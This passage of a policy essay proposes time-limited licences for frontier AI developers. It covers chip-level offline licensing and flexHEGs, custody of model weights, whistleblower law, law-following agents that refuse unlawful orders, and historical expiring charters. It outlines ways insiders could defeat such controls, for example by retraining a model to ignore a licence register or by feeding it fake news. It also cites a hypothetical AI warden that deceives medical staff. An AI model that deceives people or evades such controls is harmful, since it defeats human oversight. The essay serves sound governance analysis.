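
2. The owner loads the file. When the chip starts up, it checks that its firmware really comes from the manufacturer and is not an old version without the licensing feature.

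3. The chip checks the licence. The file must match this chip, the allowance must be sensible, the licence number must be higher than any the chip has used before, and the signature must match the regulator's public key.

4. If all of this is in order, the chip records the number, so that nobody can use the same licence twice. It then works normally and counts down the allowance.

5. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it reports an error and does no more computing until the owner supplies one.

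Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles. At around 1.7 billion cycles per second, a plausible speed for an AI chip, that is just under a week of continuous work.

This design has the same default as the Mutiny Act. Petrie and colleagues argue that there is no other reliable way to switch a chip off remotely. The owner controls what information reaches the chip, so it could block a command to stop, but it can't forge a licence signed by the regulator.

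An owner could also stockpile licences before the expiry date, so Petrie suggests that regulators issue more only after each chip provides signed evidence that it has used its old ones. Someone who stole the regulator's key could forge licences. One defence is to require signatures from several regulators, or from two-thirds of an approved group.

Another problem is that a chip may run out of space to record used licence numbers. The safest place to record them is memory that nobody can reset, and a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits of it. If each licence used one bit, 100 bits would last less than two years at one licence a week. Giving each licence a larger allowance would solve this, but chips would then keep running for longer after the developer's licence had lapsed.

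A chip that stops entirely when its licence expires also raises C, because it stops for hospitals as well as for training runs. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), which likens a chip licence to a temporary password, allows for a chip that keeps running at reduced capacity after expiry.

Petrie and colleagues propose a more precise tool called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. If somebody tried to open the case, the device would wipe its secret keys, and it could also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. Because the second processor can identify what kind of work the chip is doing, the licence could cover only some kinds of work, such as training runs above a threshold.

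When the licence ran out, the chip would fall back on baseline rules that nobody could revoke. These might allow any work on a small cluster of chips, along with specific models that the authorities had already signed as safe. Petrie and colleagues point out that most chips serving customers could then run without a licence, and owners would apply for one only to do development. The comparison of H and C favours almost exactly this kind of lapse, because training stops while the hospital's service continues.

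The drawback of a permanent approval is that the authorities can't reliably withdraw it if people later find a dangerous use for the model. They also can't reliably fix a bug in the baseline rules. And the hardware would let an insider run an approved model as easily as it would let a hospital.

### The technology and the law in 2026

In 2024 Petrie estimated that a firmware version of offline licensing could be ready within a year, and a more secure hardware version in two to four years. But by December 2026 no chipmaker was known to sell AI chips that needed a regulator's licence to run. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes offline licensing as a pause button for AI development, but warns that well-resourced attackers may be able to tamper with firmware. FlexHEGs still need substantial research, and their designers expect early versions to compromise on security.

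American law is moving towards the more modest goal of tracking chips. The Chip Security Act would require some way of verifying where advanced AI chips are, to stop smuggling to China, but it would not make chips stop working. The options for verification are inspections, statements from companies, or a signal that the chip sends when it comes online. The original Senate text, published by the US Congress in 2025, would also require exporters to report credible information that someone had moved, diverted or tampered with a chip.

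In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chipmakers, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said that staff from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had privately told him tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation. Foster used to design chips, and independent experts told Reuters for an earlier article that they agreed with him that the tracking technology was readily available.

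The bill's supporters hope to pass it as part of the annual defence bill. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported a move in July to add three export-control measures to it. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for the chip bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

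Foster's next bill would come much closer to offline licensing. Newsroom America reports that the bill, which he plans to introduce in the new year, would require a licence to operate advanced AI chips and verification of that licence before a chip could connect. Smuggling is again the main concern, but a regulator could also refuse a licence to an American developer if the law allowed it.

Chips that developers already own are the biggest gap. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, appears to have the security features that a firmware version needs, so an update might cover many older chips, but their owners would have to install it. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of future chip purchases or of the warranty. A developer whose licence has lapsed can't buy chips anyway, so that pressure works only beforehand. It makes sense to require the update when the developer first gets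 its licence.

Training a model to a given level of ability also takes less computation as methods improve. If the amount needed halved every year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 3 × 10^24 in five years, far below the original threshold and within reach of many more data centres. Regulators could lower the threshold at each renewal, but they would then have to license more and more companies. Petrie and colleagues accept that chip controls can govern only the frontier of AI, because anyone determined to do a small amount of computing will find somewhere to do it.

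### Custody of the weights

Even a perfect ban on new training would leave insiders with the weights of models they had already trained. Deleting those weights can't be undone and might destroy the evidence of a hidden loyalty. Nobody could prove that no copies remained, because a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

Handing the weights to the government would create a new set of insiders who also control an army. It might be safer to encrypt the unreleased weights under two keys, one held by the developer and the other by an independent custodian, so that neither could run the model alone. A court could hold a sealed backup of each key in case one was lost. The developer would keep its property and would regain access within hours of a renewal.

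The custodian would still have to trust that it had found every copy. FlexHEGs could help, because the weights would leave a device only in an encrypted form that only chosen devices could decrypt. Until such chips exist, custody depends on access logs, searches and employees who report what they see.

Custody would not suit released models, because the developer needs their weights in usable form to keep serving customers. Inspectors could instead check that the developer was running the released version, with its safeguards, and had not trained it further.

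### A worked example

Calder, an invented developer, is training a model on 60,000 chips that it owns. The run needs 4 × 10^26 FLOP over 200 days, which is above the threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The legislature has not renewed Calder's licence, which expires on day 0, when the run is 80 days old and 40 per cent complete. Under the rules below, which are one possible design, training halts, service continues and unreleased weights go into custody.

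| Right | Day 0 | Day 30 | Day 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a run above the threshold | Ends | Barred | Barred until a new licence |
| Finishing the current run | Stops at the next checkpoint, within 24 hours | Paused | Paused until a new licence |
| Internal deployment | Released models only, on customers' terms; supervised safety tests of others | Same, with a first review of access logs | Same, but each new safety test needs the custodian's approval |
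| Releasing new models | Ends, except for security fixes to old ones | Barred | Barred until a new licence |
| Serving existing models | Continues | Continues; essential customers submit plans for switching | Continues unless the legislature votes to end it |
| Buying or renting compute | Ends, except for repairs to customer services | Rented training capacity goes back to providers | Calder must have sold or leased out its idle training chips |
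| Holding weights | Calder keeps released models; unreleased ones go under two keys | Custodian completes a list of all known copies | Custody continues, even if Calder's owners sell the company |

By day 0 the run has used 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so the unfinished model is already over the threshold. The checkpoint goes into custody with the other unreleased weights because it might need only a little more training to be useful. If the law had let Calder finish the run, the developer would have had the complete model on day 120 without a licence, and nobody outside would have been able to use it.

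Customers should notice no change on day 0, but Calder's owners will quickly start losing money. If each chip costs $2 an hour, the idle cluster costs about $2.9 million a day, or $86 million by day 30. Calder can recover some of this by using the chips to serve customers or by leasing them to licensed companies. Most of the pressure therefore falls on the owners, who can change the management.

By day 30 inspectors need to know that no one is secretly training models on the chips. Large training runs usually need thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, so inspectors could have Calder divide the cluster into small groups with slow connections between them. This would not rule out all training, because some kinds consist largely of running the model and scoring its answers, which looks much like serving customers. Inspectors would also have to compare the amount of computing done with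 the number of customer requests.

If the legislature renews the licence on day 45, the custodian releases its key and the run restarts from the checkpoint. The run finishes on day 165 instead of day 120, so the developer's lasting losses are 45 days and some money.

By day 180, the idle chips would have cost $518 million if Calder had found no other use for them. Its rivals would probably have released better models, and some of its customers would have left. Ending Calder's remaining services would therefore do less harm than on day 0, so a legislature that was unwilling to end them then might now consider it. Selling the idle chips would make the lapse harder to reverse, since Calder would need time to replace them. But leaving 60,000 chips with an unlicensed developer indefinitely would give its insiders a strong reason to wait for inspectors to lose interest.

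Calder's insiders would know the expiry date years in advance, and could copy the weights or hide chips before day 0. Throughout the licence term, Calder should therefore have to keep the list of copies and the access logs, and be banned from stockpiling chip licences. The duties that follow a lapse, like the ban on unlicensed development, belong in permanent law.

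## What in an AI company corresponds to military discipline?

When Parliament let the Mutiny Act lapse in 1698, soldiers kept their pay and their officers, but a commander could no longer court-martial a soldier for refusing an order. To copy this, a legislature has to find a power over other people that the law gives a frontier developer's leaders, and that could expire while the company kept operating.

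An employer's ordinary authority is much weaker than military discipline. An executive can sack an engineer who refuses an order but can't have the engineer jailed, and the engineer can resign the same day. In this respect, every AI company already resembles an army whose Mutiny Act has lapsed. Any power comparable to military discipline must come from agreements that stop staff from speaking out, control of the AI agents that now do much of the work, or legal privileges that outsiders have to honour.

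### Staff who can leave but can't talk

An engineer who finds that the chief executive is building a hidden loyalty into a model can quit, but may not be free to explain why. A confidentiality agreement usually covers almost everything an employee learns at work. A non-disparagement clause forbids even true criticism of the company. The company may claim that the evidence is a trade secret, and it may be able to cancel the engineer's shares or block their sale.

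Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, and threatened in its paperwork that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after the news site Vox reported them, and said it had never taken anyone's shares.

California has since limited such terms through its frontier AI law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. According to ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025), the law bars frontier developers from adopting rules that stop a "covered employee" from disclosing certain dangers, openly or anonymously. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities endanger public health or safety, or that it has broken the law. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue could owe up to $1 million for each violation.

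The law protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they report to the authorities or certain colleagues, not to newspapers. An engineer on the training team who noticed something odd might not qualify. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect staff and contractors across the country who report security weaknesses, breaches of federal law or substantial dangers to the public. Employers could not make them sign that protection away. Congress is not known to have passed the bill.

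An expiry date would make laws like these more useful, because whistleblowers are usually safest when they report lawbreaking. While a licence is in force, an alarming training run may be legal, and an employee who reports it has to argue that it is dangerous. Once the licence has expired, continuing the run is illegal, so the employee only has to show that it is still going.

California also forbids employers to punish anyone for refusing to take part in breaking the law. This is the closest match in employment law to the loss of courts martial. Executives could still order staff to continue an unlicensed run, but they could not lawfully punish anyone who refused.

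A legislature could go further and suspend the secrecy terms themselves when a licence lapses. It could suspend non-disparagement clauses entirely, since criticism reveals no technology. Suspending all confidentiality would be reckless, because staff could then hand training methods to a rival or a foreign government. The law could instead let staff disclose confidential information to named recipients, such as the regulator and a legislative committee. But there is little reason to wait for a lapse before allowing this, because legislators need the information before they vote on renewal. Staff should be free to talk to them throughout the term.

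*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests protections for staff in a government-run AI project that would also suit a private company. One option is to protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely, a standard that is easier to meet than showing a "substantial and specific danger". Staff would also have a dissent channel that had to resolve complaints as well as record them, and a surrogate could argue the case to keep the dissenter anonymous.

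None of this removes the incentive that shares give employees to withhold damaging evidence. Suppose an engineer holds $3 million in shares and expects a refused renewal to cut their value by a fifth. Giving legislators such evidence could cost that engineer $600,000, even if the company never retaliates. A reward for useful evidence, like those that American securities regulators pay, could offset some of the loss.

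### AI agents that refuse unlawful orders

Human staff are a weaker check on a company that needs fewer of them. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* gives the example of South Korea in 2024, when several military commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis. AI systems in their place might have obeyed. The paper is mainly about government, but it adds that needing large numbers of people has also constrained companies.

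*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes building agents that refuse illegal orders. It calls an agent without this restraint an "AI henchman". Unlike a human official, a henchman doesn't risk prison or a lawsuit by breaking the law, so its main reason to obey it is to keep its boss out of trouble.

They illustrate the problem with an imaginary AI prison warden that deceives medical staff into withholding a prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner could have sued a human warden. But the AI is not a legal person, the staff acted in good faith, and the state in this example is immune from lawsuits, so the prisoner has nobody to sue.

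A law-following AI agent would serve its employer only within the law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), an evaluation of the proposal for such agents, links it to the long-standing law of agency, which assumes that human agents have their own duty to obey the law, whatever their principal wants.

Expiring licences would be a new use for this idea. If permanent law banned unlicensed training above a compute threshold, an order to continue such a run after the licence expired would be unlawful, and a law-following agent would refuse it. The agent could keep doing other work for the same company. The table gives one possible division.

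| Request after the licence lapses | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| Resume a paused training run above the threshold | Refuse |
| Write code for that run | Refuse |
| Copy unreleased weights to another server | Refuse unless the custodian has approved the move |
| Retrain a model so that it ignores the lapse | Refuse |
| Answer a hospital's questions using a released model | Continue |
| Repair a security flaw | Continue |
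| Help inspectors search the access logs | Continue |

The second row is the hardest to apply, because the purpose of a piece of code may not be clear from the code itself. An executive could divide the work into small, innocent-looking tasks and give each to a different agent. The developer would therefore have to record the project behind each task where agents and inspectors could see it. A false record would at least be evidence against whoever wrote it.

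### How an agent would learn of the lapse

A model's weights can't contain the result of a vote held after its training. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that agents will be able to look up the law and follow changes to it, because current systems can already search for and reason about legal texts. But at a frontier developer, insiders may control what the agent can read. They could tell it that the legislature had renewed the licence, or show it a fake news page.

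A signed notice would be harder to fake. Before a restricted task, the agent's software would send a random number to a public register of licences. The register would return the number with the date and the licence's status, and sign the whole message with a secret key. The random number would stop the developer from replaying an old reply, and the date would mean the agent did not have to rely on the company's clock. If no valid reply arrived within, say, three days, the agent would treat the licence as expired. This delay would keep an ordinary breakdown at the register from stopping the agent's work, but it would also give insiders up to three more days to use the agent.

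This resembles the licences for individual chips described earlier, but it is easier to defeat. Anyone who controls the weights can replace the software that checks the reply, or retrain the model to ignore the register, usually for a tiny fraction of the original training cost. Inspectors could keep a digital fingerprint of the approved model and its standing instructions, and compare it with what the company is running. If the approved agents refused to help with tampering, the plotters would need people or older models to do it.

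O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest chips that support only agents certified as law-following. Government agents could refuse to deal with uncertified ones. They favour such requirements most strongly for AI in sensitive government roles and are unsure what to demand of private companies in advance, so a rule for every frontier developer would go further than their proposals.

### Which law would the agents follow?

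Many laws would be hard for an AI agent to apply. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some laws depend on human ideas such as intent, and that an action can be harmless when a person does it but damaging when AI does it at enormous speed or scale. An expiry date avoids most of these problems, because the agent needs to know only the date, the kind of work and whether a licence is in force.

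Disputes over what the law means could still cause trouble in a crisis. A president might announce that emergency powers kept a licence in force. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require agents in the executive branch to reject a president's reading of the law. They also worry that one district judge could change the behaviour of every law-following agent in the country. They suggest sending such disputes first to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country.

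Law-following agents could also help an insider gain power by legal means, such as lobbying for a weaker licensing statute. The idea of law-following AI is also at an early stage. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises discussions among more than forty scholars and is not meant to state a consensus.

### The rules that developers already publish

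Some developers publish documents, often called constitutions, that set out how their models should behave. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority. Root rules come first, followed by OpenAI's other instructions, those of customers who build products on the model, those of users, and finally defaults that the context of a conversation can override. No message can override a root rule, even one from OpenAI. If two root rules conflict, the model should default to doing nothing.

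Several of the root rules would suit an expiring licence. A model must not adopt evading shutdown or accumulating computing power as a goal of its own. When it works independently, it must stay within an agreed scope, which can specify its permitted tools, spending limit and deadline. Every scope needs a shutdown timer, and when the timer runs out, the model stops until somebody confirms a new scope. Any agents it delegates work to must keep to the same limits and obey requests to stop.

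The timer already works like a small expiring licence, except that the person who set the task can renew it. Under the Mutiny Act, commanders could not renew their own powers. A licensing law could come closer to that rule by requiring any scope for frontier training to end no later than the developer's own licence.

OpenAI also tells its models not to enforce the law, for example by blowing the whistle on their own initiative. Law-following agents could respect this rule, since they need only refuse unlawful orders. Similarly, a soldier who ignored an order after the Mutiny Act lapsed didn't have to arrest his colonel. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one that models should pursue autonomously. An expiry date is compatible with that limit, because a model can check a licence without judging whether its developer is dangerous.

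But OpenAI writes the root rules, so its leaders could change them. A model is also supposed to follow the version of the document used in its training and ignore later ones. A rule about lapsed licences would therefore have to be in place before training, and a legislature couldn't add it in the week of the vote.

The document also leaves a gap for insiders. OpenAI says that the models it deploys publicly should comply with the document, but that models without the usual restrictions can be very useful for safety testing. An insider with a plot would want one of those unrestricted models. Even OpenAI's public models did not yet fully follow the document when it published this version.

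In September 2026 Microsoft released a 37-page draft code of conduct that it intends to use for its own models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, described it to Reuters as a constitution of sorts (*Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). The draft's stated aim is for humans to keep meaningful control over the development of superintelligence.

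A code with that aim might well require models to accept shutdown, but whether this would restrain executives depends on who can order the shutdown. If only the company's managers can, the duty strengthens their position, because they can switch off any agent that resists them. For a licence's expiry to work like that of the Mutiny Act, an agent would have to stop restricted work when the licence ended, even if every manager told it to continue.

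### Privileges that outsiders have to honour

The Mutiny Act also protected officers from a murder charge when they carried out a court martial's death sentence. A frontier developer may have similar but weaker privileges. Because the law creates them, a legislature can end them without interfering with the developer's computers.

The closest match to military discipline is a limit on liability. A legislature could protect licensed developers from some lawsuits and have that protection end when the licence expires. People harmed by later unlicensed work could then sue in the usual way. This would worry owners and insurers, but it would do little to deter an executive who expected to control the courts.

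Government contracts matter more if a developer depends on them. A lapsed licence could bar new contracts and stop payments for unlicensed work, much as Parliament controlled the army's pay as well as its discipline. Existing services might need time to wind down, for the same reason that hospitals would need it. The rule would have to bind officials as well as the company, since a president who was part of the plot would otherwise keep paying.

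Losing security clearances would cut staff off from classified projects, including military ones that a plotter might want to influence. But in the United States the executive branch grants and withdraws clearances, so it could leave a friendly company's in place or withdraw a critic's for political reasons. If clearances are to depend on the licence, the statute should require this explicitly and leave officials little discretion.

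O'Keefe and colleagues also discuss denying legal effect to what an unlawful agent does. If an AI henchman tricks somebody into a bad contract, for example, the victim could cancel it. A licensing law could similarly let customers and suppliers cancel any agreement for unlicensed work. The developer would still control its agents but could not make outsiders cooperate.

These privileges are the easiest of the possible equivalents for a legislature to suspend, but probably the least useful against a coup, because suspending them puts pressure only on a company that wants to stay in business. Control over AI agents is much closer to a commander's power, but the law can't remove it unless engineers have prepared for the lapse.

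### Where the comparison with an army fails

If Parliament removed the punishment for desertion and disobedience, thousands of soldiers could decide for themselves whether to keep serving. Software does what its training and instructions lead it to do, and whoever controls it can change both. Somebody therefore has to build in a refusal to run without a current licence, test it and maintain it, and the engineers best able to do so work for the company it is meant to restrain. Requiring a fresh notice from the register makes the legal part automatic, but the technical part still takes constant work.

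Soldiers also differed from one another, so a commander without courts martial might keep half the regiment and lose the rest. Copies of the same model are likely to respond in much the same way, so they might all refuse an executive. But anyone who found a way round the restriction on one copy could probably use it on all of them.

Unlike a regiment, model weights survive any gap in pay or staffing, so suspending command over agents is no substitute for stopping large training runs and placing unreleased weights in custody.

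An AI company also differs from the army in belonging to shareholders rather than the state. Shareholders might respond to a licensing law by demanding compensation or trying to move the company abroad. But a lapsed licence would cost them money, and they may be able to replace the executives who caused the lapse, unless the chief executive controls most of the votes.

### Safety duties have to survive the lapse

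Military discipline also protects the public from soldiers. The Ministry of Defence's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Armed Forces Act 2006 (Continuation) Order 2024* (2024) notes that the powers that would lapse with the 2006 Act cover crime as well as disobedience. A lapse meant to restrain generals would also weaken their control over a soldier who robbed a shop, although civilian courts could still try the case if the robbery happened in the UK.

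An AI company has a similar problem. At Calder, the invented developer whose licence lapsed, AI agents might be searching the network for intruders, watching other agents for signs of deception, and repairing safeguards that users had bypassed. If they all stopped on day 0, Calder's weights would become easier to steal. Staff might also leave as their shares lost value, and good security engineers could easily find other jobs.

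The law should let a developer's permission expire but keep its safety duties in force. If a regulator makes its safety rules conditions of each licence, the rules may end when the licence does, and an unlicensed developer would then owe the public less than a licensed one. The law should instead attach the duties to the models. O'Keefe and colleagues observe that legal duties could fall on anyone who develops, possesses, deploys or uses an AI agent. A duty that came with possession would last as long as the company had the model's weights.

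SB 53 is a useful starting point because its duties don't depend on a licence. Every frontier developer has to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours in some cases. But only large developers have to publish a safety framework and report their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. If a long lapse in its licence pushed a company's annual revenue below $500 million, it could escape those duties just as its security budget was shrinking. Model size would be a better test than revenue for deciding which developers have these duties.

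Somebody also has to pay for security and monitoring. If Calder needed 150 people for this work, at $600,000 each per year, they would cost $90 million a year, about as much as its idle chips cost in the first month. The law could require the developer to set this money aside while it still had a licence, in an account that its executives couldn't use for anything else.

An exemption for safety work would invite abuse, because research that makes a model better at finding security flaws also makes it better at hacking. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that Congress empower a board of technical experts to approve or reject decisions such as training a new model or expanding an AI system's permissions. The proposal is for a government project, but a similar board could settle disputes over what an unlicensed developer may call safety work.

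Urgent repairs would need a separate rule. Suppose Calder found that a model it was still serving would help customers make a pandemic virus, and that the only good fix was more training. Calder could withdraw the model at once, but a hospital might be relying on it. Most new training should not start until the board approves it. For a small, logged repair of this kind, though, it might be safer to let Calder start if the board has not answered within 24 hours, provided that inspectors could watch the work and reverse it.

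## What happened when other powerful bodies held licences that expired?

The lapse of the Mutiny Act in 1698 is one example of a legislature refusing a renewal, but it involved a state army. Powerful private bodies have also held time-limited permissions, including a trading company with its own army, a national bank, and the owners of nuclear reactors, television stations and dams. Most of them got their renewals, though some lost a great deal in the process.

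### The East India Company

The East India Company comes closest to the kind of private power that worries Forethought. Shareholders in London owned it, and by 1800 it ruled much of India with an army of well over 100,000 men. Parliament renewed its charter for only twenty years at a time. According to the UK Parliament's *East India Company and Raj 1785-1858*, this was how Parliament kept control of the company, and successive charters gradually reduced the company's commercial rights.

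The charter of 1793 left the East India Company's trading monopoly almost intact. In 1813, after years of pressure from merchants who wanted a share, Parliament opened trade with India to all British subjects. Courtenay Ilbert's *Government of India* (1922) records that the company kept its territory and its monopoly on the China and tea trades for another twenty years. Parliament also required the company to separate its commercial accounts from its government accounts, which made the next renewal easier to debate.

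In 1833 Parliament ended the East India Company's monopolies on tea and the China trade and told it to wind up its commercial business. The company continued to govern its Indian territory in trust for the Crown. The terms were generous to its shareholders, who were to receive £630,000 a year, or 10.5 per cent of the company's capital, from the revenues of India. Parliament could end the payments only by buying them out at twice the face value of the stock. Indian taxes thus replaced trade as the source of the dividend, which probably helps to explain why the shareholders accepted the change. If a legislature compensated a frontier developer's owners as generously, the owners would have little reason to replace the executives who lost the licence.

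The last renewal, in 1853, removed the expiry date, so the company would govern India until Parliament decided otherwise. Parliament did take away the directors' right to hand out jobs in India and let the Crown appoint six of the 18 directors.

The East India Company's licence came up for renewal four times, and Parliament never refused outright. The company's rule ended because of the Indian rebellion of 1857, after which an Act of 1858 transferred the government of India to the Crown. Parliament dissolved the company itself on 1 January 1874.

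Parliament took away the East India Company's trading privileges, which rival merchants wanted, before it took away the company's army, which was more dangerous. The 1813 Act even confirmed that the company's governments in India could hold courts martial for their Indian troops, a power that Parliament granted for only short periods at home. The directors were not free to use the army as they liked, because Parliament had supervised the company's political work through a Board of Control since 1784. Still, this order should worry anyone who wants to copy the scheme, because a legislature renewing an AI licence could easily make the same choice. Rival companies would lobby for access to a developer's customers or computing power, but few people would lobby for limits on what the developer's executives do with unreleased models.

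### The Second Bank of the United States

In 1816 Congress gave the Second Bank of the United States a twenty-year charter. Private investors owned most of the bank, but it held the federal government's deposits and had branches across the country. Hill points out in *The Second Bank of the United States* that the bank's predecessor had also failed to win a renewal, so Congress had already shown that it could let a national bank's charter expire.

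Senator Henry Clay, who was running for president against Andrew Jackson, persuaded Nicholas Biddle, the president of the Second Bank of the United States, to apply for renewal in 1832, four years before its charter expired, to make the bank an election issue. Congress passed the renewal and Jackson vetoed it. After winning the election, Jackson began placing the government's money in state banks instead. Biddle tried to raise C, the cost of refusing renewal, by calling in loans. He hoped that a shortage of credit would force Congress to restore the deposits and renew the charter. The shortage hurt merchants, but it helped Jackson's supporters argue that the bank had too much power.

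The federal charter expired in 1836. The bank lost its national role but kept its president and its capital, because Pennsylvania had already given it a state charter. It is the clearest example among these cases of an institution that carried on after losing its privileges. According to *Second Bank Of The United States*, the bank had far more capital than it could lend profitably to ordinary businesses in Philadelphia, so it made large loans on the shares of companies all over the country. It had to suspend payments in the panic of 1837 and again in 1841, when it failed.

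A frontier developer whose licence had lapsed might also have large amounts of idle capital and impatient investors. It could seek a licence from a state or a foreign government, or use its chips for something riskier that legislators had not foreseen. The bank's history is a reason to decide in advance what an unlicensed developer may do with its assets, and to stop states from granting substitute licences.

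Congress also had nothing ready to replace the bank. Thousands of state-chartered banks took over issuing banknotes with minimal federal regulation, and in some states almost anyone could print them, according to *Bank Notes of the Second Bank of the United States*. Jackson had removed a concentration of private power but left the public with worse money. The country did not have another central bank until 1913.

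### Nuclear reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent federal agency, licenses commercial reactors for up to 40 years and can renew a licence for 20 years at a time. If a licence expires, the owner can no longer operate the reactor but still has to look after it. The NRC's *Reactor License Renewal* (2022) explains that the 40-year limit came from economic and antitrust considerations, not from a judgement about how long reactors stay safe.

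The NRC's *Status of Initial License Renewal Applications and Industry Initiatives* lists 98 reactors that had received a first licence renewal by 6 January 2026, and no refusals. Owners had withdrawn applications for three other reactors. One was Crystal River 3 in Florida, which closed permanently two weeks after the withdrawal. The other two were at Diablo Canyon in California, whose owner later applied again.

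The main reason is probably that the NRC's renewal review is narrow. The NRC assumes its everyday regulation already keeps reactors safe, so it mostly considers whether the owner can manage ageing and how another 20 years of operation would affect the environment. Owners can usually deal with ageing parts by inspecting or replacing them. The NRC hardly considers whether the country still wants the reactor or trusts the company that runs it.

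More reactors closed for economic reasons than because of the review. By January 2022, nine reactors had shut down even though their licences had been renewed, most of them because they were losing money.

Courts and outside challengers also affected renewals more than the number of refusals suggests. In August 2012 the NRC stopped issuing renewals after a federal court struck down parts of its rule on nuclear waste. It resumed with the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania, according to Enerdata's *US NRC resumes nuclear plant license renewal (United States)*. Limerick's renewal came in October 2014, more than two years after the pause began. In February 2022 the NRC withdrew some second renewals after appeals by the campaign group Beyond Nuclear and others, according to the group's *Relicensing U.S. commercial nuclear power stations*. Both cases concerned environmental reviews. Reactors kept running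 during the 2012–2014 pause because a licence stays in force past its expiry date if the operator applied for renewal in time.

### Television and radio stations

A broadcasting licence gives a station exclusive use of a channel in its area, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decides whether to renew it. For decades the term was at most three years. Congress raised the limit in 1981 to five years for television and seven for radio, and in 1996 to eight years for both.

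Until 1996 a rival could apply for a station's channel when its licence came up for renewal, and the FCC would hold a hearing to compare the two. The FCC almost always chose the existing station, even though refusing it should have been fairly easy, since a new operator could take over the channel without viewers losing the service. Under what lawyers called the renewal expectancy, a station that had served its audience acceptably could expect to keep its licence, even if a challenger promised something better.

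In 1969 the FCC broke with this habit and gave the channel of WHDH, a Boston television station owned by a newspaper, to a group of local challengers. This alarmed broadcasters, and the following January the FCC (1970) issued a policy for contested renewals that strongly favoured existing stations with a record of substantial service. A court struck the policy down in 1971, but the expectation of renewal survived in other forms. Broadcasters kept pressing Congress for more protection, partly because even a successful defence could be costly in legal fees.

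Broadcasters got the change in the law they wanted in 1996. The FCC must now renew a station's licence if the station has served the public interest, committed no serious violations and shown no pattern of abuse. It can consider a rival applicant only after it has refused to renew the existing station's licence. Refusals were already rare before 1996 and became rarer afterwards.

In 1969 a federal appeals court overturned the FCC's renewal of the licence of WLBT, a television station in Jackson, Mississippi, after a church group and local residents challenged it. The FCC had renewed the licence despite the station's long record of hostility to the civil rights movement and of shutting out its many Black viewers. A non-profit group ran the station while the FCC chose a permanent owner. If an AI developer were refused renewal, a similar caretaker could serve its existing models for a while,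 which is a promising answer to the worry that refusal would cut off its customers.

The FCC can also take milder steps than refusing to renew a licence. In a May notice to broadcasters, the FCC (2026) listed fines, renewal with conditions, renewal for a shorter term, and an order to apply for renewal early.

In April 2026 the FCC told eight stations owned by ABC to apply early for licence renewal, shortly after a joke by the network's comedian Jimmy Kimmel had infuriated President Trump. None of the eight licences expired before 2028, and the one for New York had about five years left. Szóka and Cohn (2026), in *Opposition of TechFreedom to Petitions to Deny*, a filing in support of ABC, argued that the FCC was avoiding the safeguards that apply to revocation, which would require it to justify itself at a hearing. They wrote that, apart from an order to another broadcaster the day before,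 the FCC had last demanded an early renewal in 1972, and then only seven months early. The FCC said it acted because of possible breaches of its employment rules and because it has a duty to check that stations serve the public.

ABC sued in August. According to CBS News' *ABC asks federal judge to block FCC's early license review, citing retaliation*, ABC's lawyer told the court that waiting for the decision was like sitting with its "head on a guillotine". On 25 November Judge Loren AliKhan blocked the FCC's early licence review for now, finding that ABC would probably succeed in showing that the government was retaliating against its speech. Kunzelman and Bedayn report in *Judge blocks FCC push for early license review for ABC* that she declined to forbid future threats in general, and that the FCC expects to win in the end.

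The FCC put ABC under pressure for seven months without refusing it anything, because it could reopen the question whenever it chose. For a private licence, stopping officials from bringing the end date forward, except through revocation, is therefore as important as stopping them from postponing it.

### Edwards Dam

A company that wants to run a private hydroelectric dam on an American river usually needs a licence from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which can last up to 50 years. When the licence expires, FERC can renew it, give it to someone else or refuse. The law also lets the federal government take over the project, though it has apparently never done so. Since 1986 FERC has had to give fish, recreation and the environment the same consideration as electricity, so its review is much broader than a nuclear reactor's licence renewal, which looks at whether the parts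 are wearing out.

In November 1997 the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) refused to renew the licence for Edwards Dam, which had stood across the Kennebec River in Augusta, Maine, since 1837. It also ordered the owner to remove the dam, the first time it had done this against an owner's wishes. The dam blocked salmon, shad and other fish from their spawning grounds, and FERC's staff had concluded that removing it would cost less than building the passages the fish needed.

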